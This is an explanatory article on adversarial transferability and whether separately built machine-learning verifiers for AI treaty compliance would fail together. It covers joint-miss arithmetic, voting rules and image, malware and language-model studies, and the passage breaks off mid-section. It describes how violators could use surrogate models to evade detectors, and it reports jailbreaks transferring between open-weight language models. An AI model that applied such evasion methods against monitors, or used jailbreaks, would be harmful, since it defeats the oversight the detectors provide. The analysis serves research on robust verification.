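# Adversarial transferability and the independence of machine-learning verifiers

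## What machine-learning verifiers do and what independence would mean

Adversarial transferability is the tendency of an input designed to mislead one machine-learning model to mislead others too, including models that other people trained separately. Most research on it concerns programs that label images, but it also matters for verifying agreements between governments to limit artificial intelligence. Each government will want evidence that the others are complying, and several proposals for supplying it rely on automated detectors. One detector might inspect a developer's training records, another the finished model, and another the electricity that a data centre draws. Much of the promise of these proposals comes from using several detectors, since one should catch a violation that another misses. The more often the detectors miss the same violations, the less this helps, and a violator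 with time and money will look for violations that they all miss.

### What an agreement would have to check

A treaty might forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, or bar the wide release of a model until it has passed certain safety tests. To enforce such rules, someone has to check factual claims, some of which are about training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several that suitably designed chips could help confirm, including how much computation a run used, which data and techniques went into it, and where the chips were. Other claims are about a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. For instance, an inspector may need to know that the weights a developer submitted for safety tests are the ones it now uses to serve customers. Still other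 claims are about workloads, the computation that chips are running at a given time. An operator may declare that a data centre only runs inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, while part of it is training a new model.

Methods for checking these claims are at very different stages of development. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and stress that all need more research and testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, sets out a more detailed plan for AI projects that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. Under this plan, inspectors must establish four things: that declared computing happened as declared, that the declared models, data and code obey the rules, that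 known data centres run no large undeclared computations, and that no large data centres are hidden.

A violator has to get past only one of the four tasks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest task, as Baker and colleagues point out. An excellent search for hidden data centres does not help a regime that cannot check what the known ones are doing. A backup is useful only if it covers the same task as the check it backs up.

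### Six layers, and where learned models enter

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to supply that backup, and they call the layers "largely independent". They use "layer" to mean a family of similar mechanisms, one for each of the four tasks, so any fully working layer could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Possible role for a learned model |
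|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip signs records of the code and data it ran | AI auditors test the declared models, data and code |
| Network taps | Separate devices log samples of the data passing between chips or servers | AI auditors compare the logs with the declared workload |
| Analog sensors, with partial re-running of declared work | Meters record power draw and similar quantities; trusted chips repeat random segments of the work | A model matches physical signatures to workloads; another looks for code and data designed to cheat the re-run |
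| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | None needed |
| Interviews of personnel | Employees answer inspectors' questions | None needed |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, signals and cyber intelligence | None proposed |

Learned analysis could therefore be used in the three technical layers, though it is optional there, and the three layers that depend on people do not need it. Baker and colleagues designed their protocols for hard-coded tests, cautiously assuming that AI auditors might not be available. They treated AI agents that devise their own follow-up tests as something that may become feasible. Such agents have considerable appeal because a hard-coded test works only if its designer foresees the trick, and a human auditor cannot forget the trade secrets he has read.

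The layers are "largely independent" in how they collect evidence. A flaw in a chip's security features need not affect a power meter clamped to its supply cable. But if the same machine-learning verifier, or three closely related ones, analyses the records in all three technical layers, code that the verifier wrongly passes gets through all three. Nobody has demonstrated the independence of the equipment in practice either, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

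The most familiar learned component is the workload classifier, a model that uses measurements such as power draw to infer what kind of computation a chip is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it as a separate monitoring mechanism. Baker and colleagues rank the coarse version, which distinguishes AI training from AI use, as only a supplement, because many rules forbid particular kinds of training and a broad label cannot show whether one of those has occurred. They include in the sensor layer a finer version that would match a chip's physical signature to a specific declared workload. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from the power draw of a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used a meter outside the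 chips to detect training hidden in a workload declared as inference.

### Errors, attacks and transfer

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually after training on examples labeled with the right answers. In a verifier, which is a system that checks whether a claim is true, a classifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by flagging compliant work. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which an input is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

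These are the errors a detector makes when nobody is trying to fool it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model misjudges it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard vocabulary of the US standards agency NIST, requires the altered input to stay similar to the original by some measure of distance. That makes sense for a photograph, because the attacker wants it to still look innocent to people. A country that trains a forbidden model has no original to resemble, but the disguised activity must still produce the model at a cost the country can bear. The broader term "evasion input" includes this case, since it means any input or activity shaped so that a detector fails to flag it.

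How well an attacker can shape a verifier's input depends on his access to the model. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about how it works inside, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the verdicts. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. An AI agreement might well create such an adversary, because neither side will admit the other's devices to its data centres without vetting them. Baker and colleagues note that such openness lets outsiders stress-test a mechanism but also helps a violator fool it. They suggest publishing some details and withholding others.

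Secrecy protects a detector less if attacks transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. An attacker who cannot examine the target model can build or obtain a stand-in, called a surrogate, develop an input against it, and try that input on the target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) give the usual measure of transfer in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. If P inputs fool the surrogate and Q of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is Q/P. For example, if 200 inputs fool model A and 120 of them also fool model B, the rate from A to B is 60%. The rate from B to A may be different.

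### The arithmetic of joint misses

If two detectors each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, a violation missed by the first is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Both then miss the same violation 1% of the time (10% of 10%). A third independent detector with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.1%. These low rates make stacking imperfect detectors look very attractive.

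Now let the misses correlate. Write p for the miss rate of each detector and ρ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same violations. The joint miss rate is then

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the joint miss rate if the detectors were independent. The second is the covariance of the two misses, the extra probability due to their tendency to occur together. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the sum is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, which is 5.5%. The joint rate would be 10% if the detectors were perfect copies and 1% if they were independent, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the reduction that an independent second detector would provide.

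The joint miss rate can also be calculated from the transfer rate, which is the share of inputs evading the first detector that also evade the second. If the first detector misses 10% of inputs and 60% of those also evade the second, the joint miss rate is 6%. If the detectors were independent, the transfer rate would equal the second detector's ordinary miss rate, here 10%, not zero. Detectors can do better than independence if each is strong exactly where the other is weak. Their misses are then negatively correlated, and the joint miss rate can fall to zero.

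The 60% in this sum is a share of all the violations that evade the first detector, for whatever reason. Published transfer rates usually count only inputs that an attacker built with a particular method to fool the first model. A 60% transfer rate in an image experiment is therefore evidence that two models' misses can be correlated, but a poor estimate of how often two treaty detectors would miss the same violation.

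### Rules for combining alarms

If the rule is to act when any detector raises an alarm, a violation goes undetected only when every detector misses it. But the rule also increases false alarms. If ten independent detectors each raise a false alarm on 1% of honest inspections, the chance that none of them raises one is 0.99 to the tenth power, about 90.4%. The other 9.6% or so of honest inspections end in an alarm, which is about 96 false accusations per thousand honest inspections.

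Stricter rules require several detectors to agree. The table compares a few of these rules for detectors that each miss 10% of violations and raise false alarms on 1% of honest work. The third column adds a common cause, a trick or blind spot that defeats every detector at once on 1% of violations, while keeping each detector's overall miss rate at 10%.

| Alarms needed to act | Missed, independent detectors | Missed, with a common cause | False alarms, independent detectors |
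|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% | 0.001% |
| 1 of 10 | one in ten billion | 1.0% | 9.6% |

With independent detectors, going from five to ten makes an already tiny joint miss rate much smaller. With the common cause, the extra detectors don't reduce the joint miss rate, which is already at its floor of 1%, but they still nearly double the false alarms. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when one cause makes several safeguards fail at once. As detectors are added, even a rare common-mode failure soon accounts for most of the joint miss rate.

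The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification to focused investigations, then temporary pauses and partial penalties. It would be reasonable to request clarification after a single alarm but to require agreement among verifiers, or better evidence, before imposing a penalty.

Some designers would have the detectors vote more formally. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose giving several AI models the same input and having the system act only on an answer that enough of them share. The proposal covers AI systems in general, with self-driving cars and chatbots among the examples, and does not deal with treaties. It borrows a technique from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault is a component that misbehaves in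 any way, including maliciously. A classical result holds that a group can still reach a sound agreement with f such components if it has at least 3f + 1 members. Tolerating one bad member therefore takes a group of four, three of whom must agree.

In an inspection, the share of violations missed depends on whether the three votes are needed to clear a site or to accuse someone. If three of four independent detectors must agree before a site is cleared, the detectors of the previous table miss 0.37% of violations. If three must agree before anyone is accused, they miss 5.2%. deVadoss and Artzt call the quorum a conservative approach to safety, since nothing happens until enough members approve. That is right when acting is dangerous, and for an inspector the dangerous act is certifying a site.

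The result assumes that no more than f members are faulty but gives no reason why the number should stay that low. As deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge, the guarantee fails if a single flaw can flip more than f of them. They therefore want the models to differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware, training data and vendor, an approach that engineers call design diversity. They cite the Space Shuttle, which carried four computers running identical software and a fifth with independently written software in case the four shared a bug. But an evasion input can cause errors even when every model is working properly and honestly run, and the protocol ensures that they all receive the same input. Unless the models respond to it differently, the vote only counts the same mistake several times. In their self-driving example, deVadoss and Artzt do let the modules use different sensors, which is a stronger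 kind of difference than another architecture.

### Average cases and chosen cases

The calculations so far have used averages. To measure a joint miss rate, a tester collects violations, runs the detectors on them and counts those that none of the detectors flags. Each violation counts in proportion to how often it appears in the collection. An attacker, however, needs only one violation that gets past all the detectors, and can use it every time.

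Suppose the collection holds 10,000 violations and 100 of them evade both detectors. The joint miss rate is 1%, but a violator who knows one of those 100 and can repeat it will evade both detectors every time, or nearly every time if the measurements are noisy. If none of the 10,000 had evaded both detectors, we could say with 95% confidence that the true joint miss rate was below about 0.03%, but only for violations drawn in the same way as those in the collection. A violator may invent a kind of violation that the tester never thought to include. A low average joint miss rate therefore puts no upper limit on the miss rate for a chosen attack.

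The average does matter for an attacker who tries violations at random. If 6% of violations evade both detectors, he needs about 17 attempts on average to find one that does. At 1% he needs about 100, and he has a 95% chance of finding one within 300. Against detectors in operation, even the first attempt would probably get him caught. On private copies, the attempts take only computing time, and a skilled attacker does not search at random. Transfer matters so much for verification because, if success against a surrogate carries over to the detectors in operation, the violator can make all his failed attempts in private.

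The relevant measure for cases chosen by an adversary is the detectors' joint miss rate under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Joint attacks, which search for a single input that fools every detector at once, are especially relevant. A failed search shows only that this attacker found nothing with this method and budget, but such tests are still much closer to what a treaty would need to establish than an average over ordinary cases.

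Researchers draw three different conclusions about separately built verifiers. One is that attacks transfer between models because the models learn from similar data in similar ways and so share a weakness, which means more classifiers add little protection. Another is that transfer is partial and depends on the attack and the models, and that suitable training can reduce it. The last is that independence requires separate measurements, because models that read the same signal remain vulnerable to the same manipulation of it.

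## The case that transfer reveals a shared weakness

People who expect separately built verifiers to fail together reason from how classifiers learn. Training rewards a model for using any pattern in its examples that helps predict the right answer, whether or not a person would notice the pattern. If two teams never meet but train on similar examples, their models will therefore tend to learn the same patterns. If an attacker can easily alter some of these patterns, both models have the same weakness. Separate authorship would then guard against one team's carelessness or bad faith, but not against an evasion input.

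### Attacks that cross between models

Researchers noticed transfer almost as soon as they found adversarial examples for neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) credits the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 altered images so that one network misclassified them and then tested them on other networks. Some of these networks had a different number of layers or different internal functions, and some were trained on a different subset of the training images. All of them misclassified the altered images unusually often. The result with different training images surprised the researchers most, because a quirk that a network learns from particular images should not appear in a network trained on different ones.

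Those models were all neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) asked in *Transferability in Machine Learning* whether attacks also transfer between models that work in quite different ways. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and five kinds of model: neural networks; logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; support vector machines, which draw a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples; decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests; and nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the training images most like it.

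They first tested transfer between models of the same kind. They split the training images into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000, trained one model of each of five kinds on each set, and altered 10,000 test images to fool each of the 25 models. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. They transferred less often between models of the other three kinds.

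To test transfer between different kinds of model, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images. The support vector machine misclassified 91% of the images altered to fool logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87% of them. The neural network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38% of altered images depending on which model the attack had targeted. Part of that range may be due to differences in attack strength, since the alterations made against the decision tree were only about a tenth as large as the others.

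Papernot and colleagues also had the five models vote, taking the most common answer as the group's decision. This follows the principle of design diversity, since five different methods contribute to one decision. The group still misclassified up to 44% of the images altered to fool only logistic regression, the simplest of the five. An inspector who investigates whenever any one detector flags a problem would have done better. The neural network never misclassified more than 38% of a batch, so at most 38% of the images can have fooled all five models at once, and the true figure may be much lower.

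In the same work, the team attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without access to their internals. They sent 800 queries to each service, trained a logistic regression model on the answers, and altered images to fool that substitute model. Amazon's classifier then misread 96% of the altered images and Google's 89%. However, the substitute was trained on the target's own answers, which a treaty violator couldn't get without being able to query the verifier.

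*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, lists later findings of transfer, even between models that do different jobs, such as finding the objects in an image and marking out its regions. When there are many possible labels, an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer rarely gets the same one from a second model. This doesn't protect a detector that only separates compliant work from violations, because any error on a violation is the one the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* makes this point about security classifiers in general, most of which also choose between two labels.

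### Transfer between two linear classifiers

The simplest case in which to see why an attack should carry over at all is that of two linear classifiers, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. Let x be the list of measurements, and let detectors A and B compute the scores

s_A = a · x + c_A and s_B = b · x + c_B,

where a and b are lists of weights and c_A and c_B are constants. A positive score raises an alarm. For a linear classifier the list of weights is also the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input raises the score fastest. Suppose the attacker can see only A, and his perturbation budget lets him move the input by a distance ε. He lowers A's score most by stepping directly against its gradient:

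δ = −ε a / |a|,

where |a| is the norm, or length, of a. The same step changes B's score by

b · δ = −ε (a · b) / |a| = −ε |b| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The attacker never looked at B, yet he lowers its score by ε times the norm of B's gradient times the cosine of the angle. If B's score stood at m above zero, its margin, the step fools B when

cos θ > m / (ε |b|).

With a margin of 1, a norm of 2 and a budget of 0.6, an attacker with full access to B could lower its score by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than the margin. An attacker working from A lowers it by 1.2 cos θ, so the attack succeeds when cos θ exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. This requires θ to be less than about 34 degrees.

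| Cosine between the gradients | Fall in B's score at ε = 0.6 | Step against A needed to fool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical directions) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 5 |
| 0.036 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | no step suffices |

The row for 0.036 gives the typical size of the cosine between two random directions among 784 measurements, one for each pixel in an MNIST image. Such a cosine is usually about one over the square root of the number of measurements. If two detectors' weights were unrelated, an attack developed on A would need a step about 28 times as long as one aimed at B itself, and half the time it would push B's score the wrong way. The transfer rates that Papernot and colleagues measured are therefore hard to explain by chance, so the models' gradients must point in related directions.

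Similar training data would produce that relation. Suppose each detector's weights are the sum of a shared part, which reflects real regularities in the data, and an accidental part, which reflects the particular examples it saw and randomness in its training. If the accidental parts are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, and the cosine between the two gradients is about 1/(1 + r²), where r is the length of the accidental part relative to the shared one. The cosine exceeds 0.83 when the accidental part is less than about 45% as long as the shared part. More data usually shrinks the accidental part. This is a problem for verification, because two teams that improve their detectors may also make them more alike, and so more vulnerable to the same step.

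Neural networks may be close enough to linear for the argument to apply. *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) attributed adversarial examples mainly to networks' linear response to their inputs, whereas earlier accounts had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting (learning accidents in the training set). A linear response lets many tiny changes add up. If the weights average 0.1 in size, moving each of 784 pixels by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by almost 0.8, though no single pixel has visibly changed. The paper's account was also the first explanation offered for why attacks carry over between architectures and training sets.

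### Measuring the alignment of gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) extends the linear argument to models in general. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, instead of the score. For small changes, the target's loss rises according to the same formula that gave the drop in B's score. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the full damage that an attacker can do without seeing the target.

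They first tested the measure on telling handwritten eights from nines. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on a different 5,900, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, neural networks and random forests (groups of decision trees that vote), and repeated the experiment ten times. When the cosine between two models was high, attacks developed separately on each tended to change an image in similar ways, and an attack developed on the surrogate came closer to doing as much damage to the target as a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data worked about as well as the others, so an attacker did not need much data, provided it resembled the target's.

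The second test by Demontis and colleagues is closer to a verifier's job. Classifiers had to detect malicious Android applications from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an application requests a particular permission. Disguised malware, like a disguised training run, must still work. Removing a feature might break the program, so they allowed the attacker only to add features. The main findings held under this restriction. Random forests were a partial exception, because an attack that changes only a few features seldom affects all the trees.

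An inspectorate with access to two verifiers could quickly compute this cosine before running any attack. But a low value would not be enough to clear the pair. In the worked example, raising the norm of B's gradient from 2 to 5 lowers the cosine needed to fool it from 0.83 to 0.33. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more heavily regularised models, which are trained to be smoother, have smaller gradients and are harder to fool than complex models of the same kind. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the attacker's budget grows, and a state hiding a training run may have a large budget.

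### Regions that several models misjudge

The cosine compares two models along a single direction for each input. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for the largest set of perpendicular changes to a given image that would each fool the model on their own. If the score were exactly linear, the number of such changes would be (ε|b|/m)², rounded down and capped at the number of measurements. In the earlier example, with a budget of 0.6, the formula gives 1.44, so there is only one such change. Raising the budget to 5, about eight times as large, gives 100.

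With a perturbation budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 perpendicular directions in which changing a digit image fooled one neural network. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The two networks therefore shared a region of errors with about 25 dimensions, and an attacker does not need precise knowledge of either model to exploit such a region. The overlap was much smaller for a pair of convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. Only about two of the 15 directions found on the first network also fooled the second, though random combinations still fooled it 63% of the time.

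Such shared regions suggest that the models draw their boundaries between classes in nearly the same places. To check, Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to move from each test image before logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network changed their answers. They moved in straight lines towards the nearest image of another class, an adversarial example and a random point. In most cases, the gap between two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either of them. In the direction of the nearest image of another digit, for example, the boundary of logistic regression was about 4 units away, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. A step that goes slightly past one boundary will usually cross the other as well. The team saw the same pattern in data on Android malware.

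The researchers then defended one of two neural networks with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set. The average gap between the networks' boundaries in the adversarial direction rose from 0.32 to 0.63. But the undefended network's boundary was only 1.64 away, so an attack aimed at that network could still cross both boundaries by going 0.63 further, a total distance of about 2.3. On these figures, a country that used this form of training while its rival did not would not have moved its detector's boundary far enough to stop the transfer.

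A budget of 5 is generous, however. It exceeds the distance from a typical image to logistic regression's boundary, which was 4 units when measured toward a real image of another digit. The figure of 25 dimensions comes from attacks with that budget on two small networks in 2017, and it would shrink with a smaller budget. Image experiments can't establish whether a violator's budget is comparatively large or small, because that depends on how much he can alter a chip's power draw or a training record before the violation is no longer worthwhile.

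### A weakness in the data

If boundaries coincide because the data determine them, it should be possible to fool models without using any model to design the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with images of threes and sevens. They computed the average image of each digit, then shifted every image a fixed distance in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. People could still read the digits easily, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. The accuracy of four kinds of model fell as follows.

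| Model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 76% |

The same method worked on malware classifiers. By changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average, it reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. An attacker who uses it needs no surrogate, only examples of both classes, which for a verifier would mean examples of permitted and forbidden activity.

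An average is a crude summary, and the convolutional network resisted it fairly well. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a more general account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that computes a number from the input. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed each input, within a set limit, to make the feature as misleading as possible. Some useful features are not robust, because a small change to the input can reverse them. Ordinary training does not distinguish these from robust features, because it rewards only accuracy on the training examples.

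To test whether such features matter in practice, they ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal photographs.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class for it, say cat.
3. Alter the photograph very slightly until the classifier labels it a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
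4. Put the altered photograph in a new training set with the label "cat", and do the same for the other photographs. To a person, the new set appears to be full of wrong labels.
5. Train a fresh classifier on the new set alone.
6. Test the fresh classifier on normal, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Surprisingly, the fresh classifier labelled 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly, where guessing would score 10% and training on the normal set scored 95.3%. On larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, it reached 87.9%, against 96.6% for normal training.

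The fresh classifier never saw a normal, correctly labeled photograph of a cat, so it could only learn about cats from the slight alterations that made other things register as cats. Since this helped it recognize real cats, the alterations must contain patterns that real photographs of cats also contain, rather than merely exploit a fault in the first classifier. The first classifier was responding to a true statistical sign of cats that people do not see and an attacker can forge. Another team's model trained on photographs of cats is likely to learn the same sign, and the forgery will then work on that model too.

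Visible shapes could have helped the classifier, for instance if dogs that already looked a little like cats were easier to relabel as cats. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. Their second version of the experiment is much harder to explain that way, because they relabelled by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. Visible shape then pointed consistently to the wrong label, and a classifier that relied on it would do worse on normal photographs. The fresh classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet photographs.

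The converse experiment supports the same conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features used by a model that already resisted attack. A new model trained on these photographs in the ordinary way, with no defence, also resisted attack to a considerable degree. Changing only the data had removed much of the weakness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vulnerability comes from a programmer's mistake or a particular architecture.

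Ilyas and colleagues also tested the link to transfer directly. They made a relabelled training set using ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and trained five other architectures on it. Attacks on ResNet-50 most often fooled normally trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from this set. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if shared features cause transfer. They do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite some that another researcher designed not to transfer.

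Even some critics of the wider theory accept this explanation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, asks whether these features are real aspects of the world or artifacts, but accepts that they explain a puzzling fact about transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their reality in its title, but grants that the theory explains transfer well. The dispute matters little for verification, because an artifact that two detectors both rely on is as dangerous as a real feature.

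On this account, the source of a detector's training data matters much more than who built it. Two rival governments might each record the power draw of the same model of chip during training and inference, in separate laboratories and without exchanging any data. They would still be sampling almost the same distribution, and their classifiers would probably rely on many of the same signs. The risk would then depend mainly on how many of those signs a violator could easily alter. If both detectors relied only on signs the violator could not change without giving up the training run, both would be safe despite their similarity.

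### Shared representations in language models

The language models that might one day audit code and training records are very different from image classifiers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* provides evidence from 20 language models with publicly available weights and 33 jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. The researchers compared the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a text, while the models read harmless prompts. Jailbreaks transferred more often between models with more similar representations, so comparing two models on harmless prompts helped predict whether the same jailbreaks would work on both. A jailbreak that worked strongly on one model was also more likely to work on another.

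Shared family could also explain this correlation, because the 20 models came from only three families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and models in the same family may share both their representations and their safety training. So the researchers also raised the similarity deliberately. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In the pair that changed most, a Gemma model and a Qwen model, a measure of similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred to the other model more often than before, although the student had never seen how that model answered a harmful request. The experiment was small, with only three pairs and one short round of training, but it makes the correlation harder to attribute to shared family alone.

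This result suggests that even if a verifier's operators kept every verdict on a suspected violation secret, an attacker who collected enough of the verifier's routine output might still be able to build a good surrogate. It also suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve. The researchers connect their finding to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models with different architectures and training come to represent the world in similar ways.

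Similarity between the models in the study was still far from complete, and rarely exceeded 0.5 before the imitation training. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which compares attacks on several types of model, found that attacks aimed at internal representations often fail to transfer, but can do so between models whose representations are closely enough aligned. Two governments that each adapted the same open-weight language model into an auditor would start with representations this closely aligned, however carefully they kept their later work apart.

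## The case that transfer is partial and depends on the attack

A shared weakness explains why an attack can transfer from one model to another, but not how often it will. In the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues alone, transfer rates ran from under 1% to over 94%. Some researchers treat this spread as the main finding, and while they accept that separately trained models often learn the same exploitable patterns, they deny that shared failure is a general law. They think a transfer rate applies only to a particular combination of attacker's goal, surrogate, target, perturbation budget and kind of input. An inspectorate would therefore have to measure it for its own verifiers. If two detectors turned out to share few misses under serious attack, they would be worth running together, however often attacks transfer between models that classify photographs.

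### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both on five networks that choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They altered 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly to fool one network, then tested the altered images on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images also fooled the second network, depending on the pair. The targeted images always produced the chosen label on the first network, but did so on a second network only 0% to 4% of the time.

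Adversarial images did not reliably transfer better between networks of similar design. Three of the five networks were ResNets of different depths, but images made against VGG-16, an older design, fooled the smallest ResNet slightly more often than images made against the other two ResNets. The size of the alteration mattered more. Very small changes fooled the network under attack but transferred poorly, so the team had to allow much larger ones to get the rates above.

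To see why the chosen labels failed to carry over, Liu and colleagues altered one photograph along two perpendicular directions and recorded the label each network gave. All five gave the right label within nearly the same small region, so a step that left the region on one network usually left it on the others. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels, so a step that produced the chosen label on one network could produce a different one on another.

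When a detector reports only "compliant" or "violation", any error on a violation gives the attacker the answer they want, so the relevant rates are the 61% to 95%, not the 0% to 4%. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) encountered the same situation in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* when they attacked commercial image services. They scored "wrong answer" and "the attacker's answer" separately for object recognition, but the two scores were the same for services that classify faces as male or female.

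Which service looked weaker depended on the direction of the error. Averaged over all the attacks, Alibaba's service misread 8.2% of altered female faces and 4.9% of altered male ones, while Baidu's misread 6.9% and 11.7%. A violator cares only about violations that pass as compliant, so a test that pools both kinds of error could rank two detectors wrongly.

Detectors that classify a chip's workload as one of hundreds might recover some of the difficulty of targeted attacks. An inspector could compare each detector's label with the operator's declaration. The violator would then need to make two detectors output the same false label, which is much closer to a targeted attack. He could still look for a label that both detectors readily output and then declare that workload. Nobody seems to have tested how much protection would remain.

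Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular, although attacks transferred well. This does not fit easily with the gradient-based explanation of transfer. Part of the reason may be the size of the images. Two random directions among some 150,000 pixel values have a typical cosine of about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05 would look like zero and still be about 20 times what chance would give. The attack that transferred also took 100 steps, following the gradient as it changed, whereas the cosine describes only the first step. An inspectorate therefore cannot conclude from nearly perpendicular gradients that two detectors are independent, and only an attack can test whether they are.

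### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

If every adversarial example exploited a pattern in the data that all models learn, every attack would tend to transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this is not so by building attacks that work on one classifier and almost no other. He trained a target classifier f on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ten more classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. He then altered each photograph x, in small steps, to reduce

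L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten others,

where L is the loss, t is the wrong label the attacker wants and y is the right one. The first term falls as the target classifier moves towards the wrong label. The second stays low only if the other ten keep giving the right label. The search therefore looks for a change that fools f and leaves its siblings alone.

For nearly every photograph, Nakkiran's method found changes that fooled the target classifier but not a new one. When he limited how far any single pixel value could move, the altered photographs fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained classifier of the same design only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack under the same limit transferred 52.1% of the time. When he instead limited the overall size of the change, his method transferred 1.7% of the time and the ordinary attack 82.5%. These attacks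 were targeted, so the ordinary attack's rates also qualify the finding of Liu and colleagues by showing that a chosen label can transfer quite often when there are only ten labels and the models share a design and training data.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a fresh classifier on altered, relabelled photographs. Under the pixel limit, a classifier trained on photographs altered by the ordinary attack labelled 23.7% of normal photographs correctly. With Nakkiran's own altered photographs the figure was 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so his alterations contained nothing that helps to recognise real objects.

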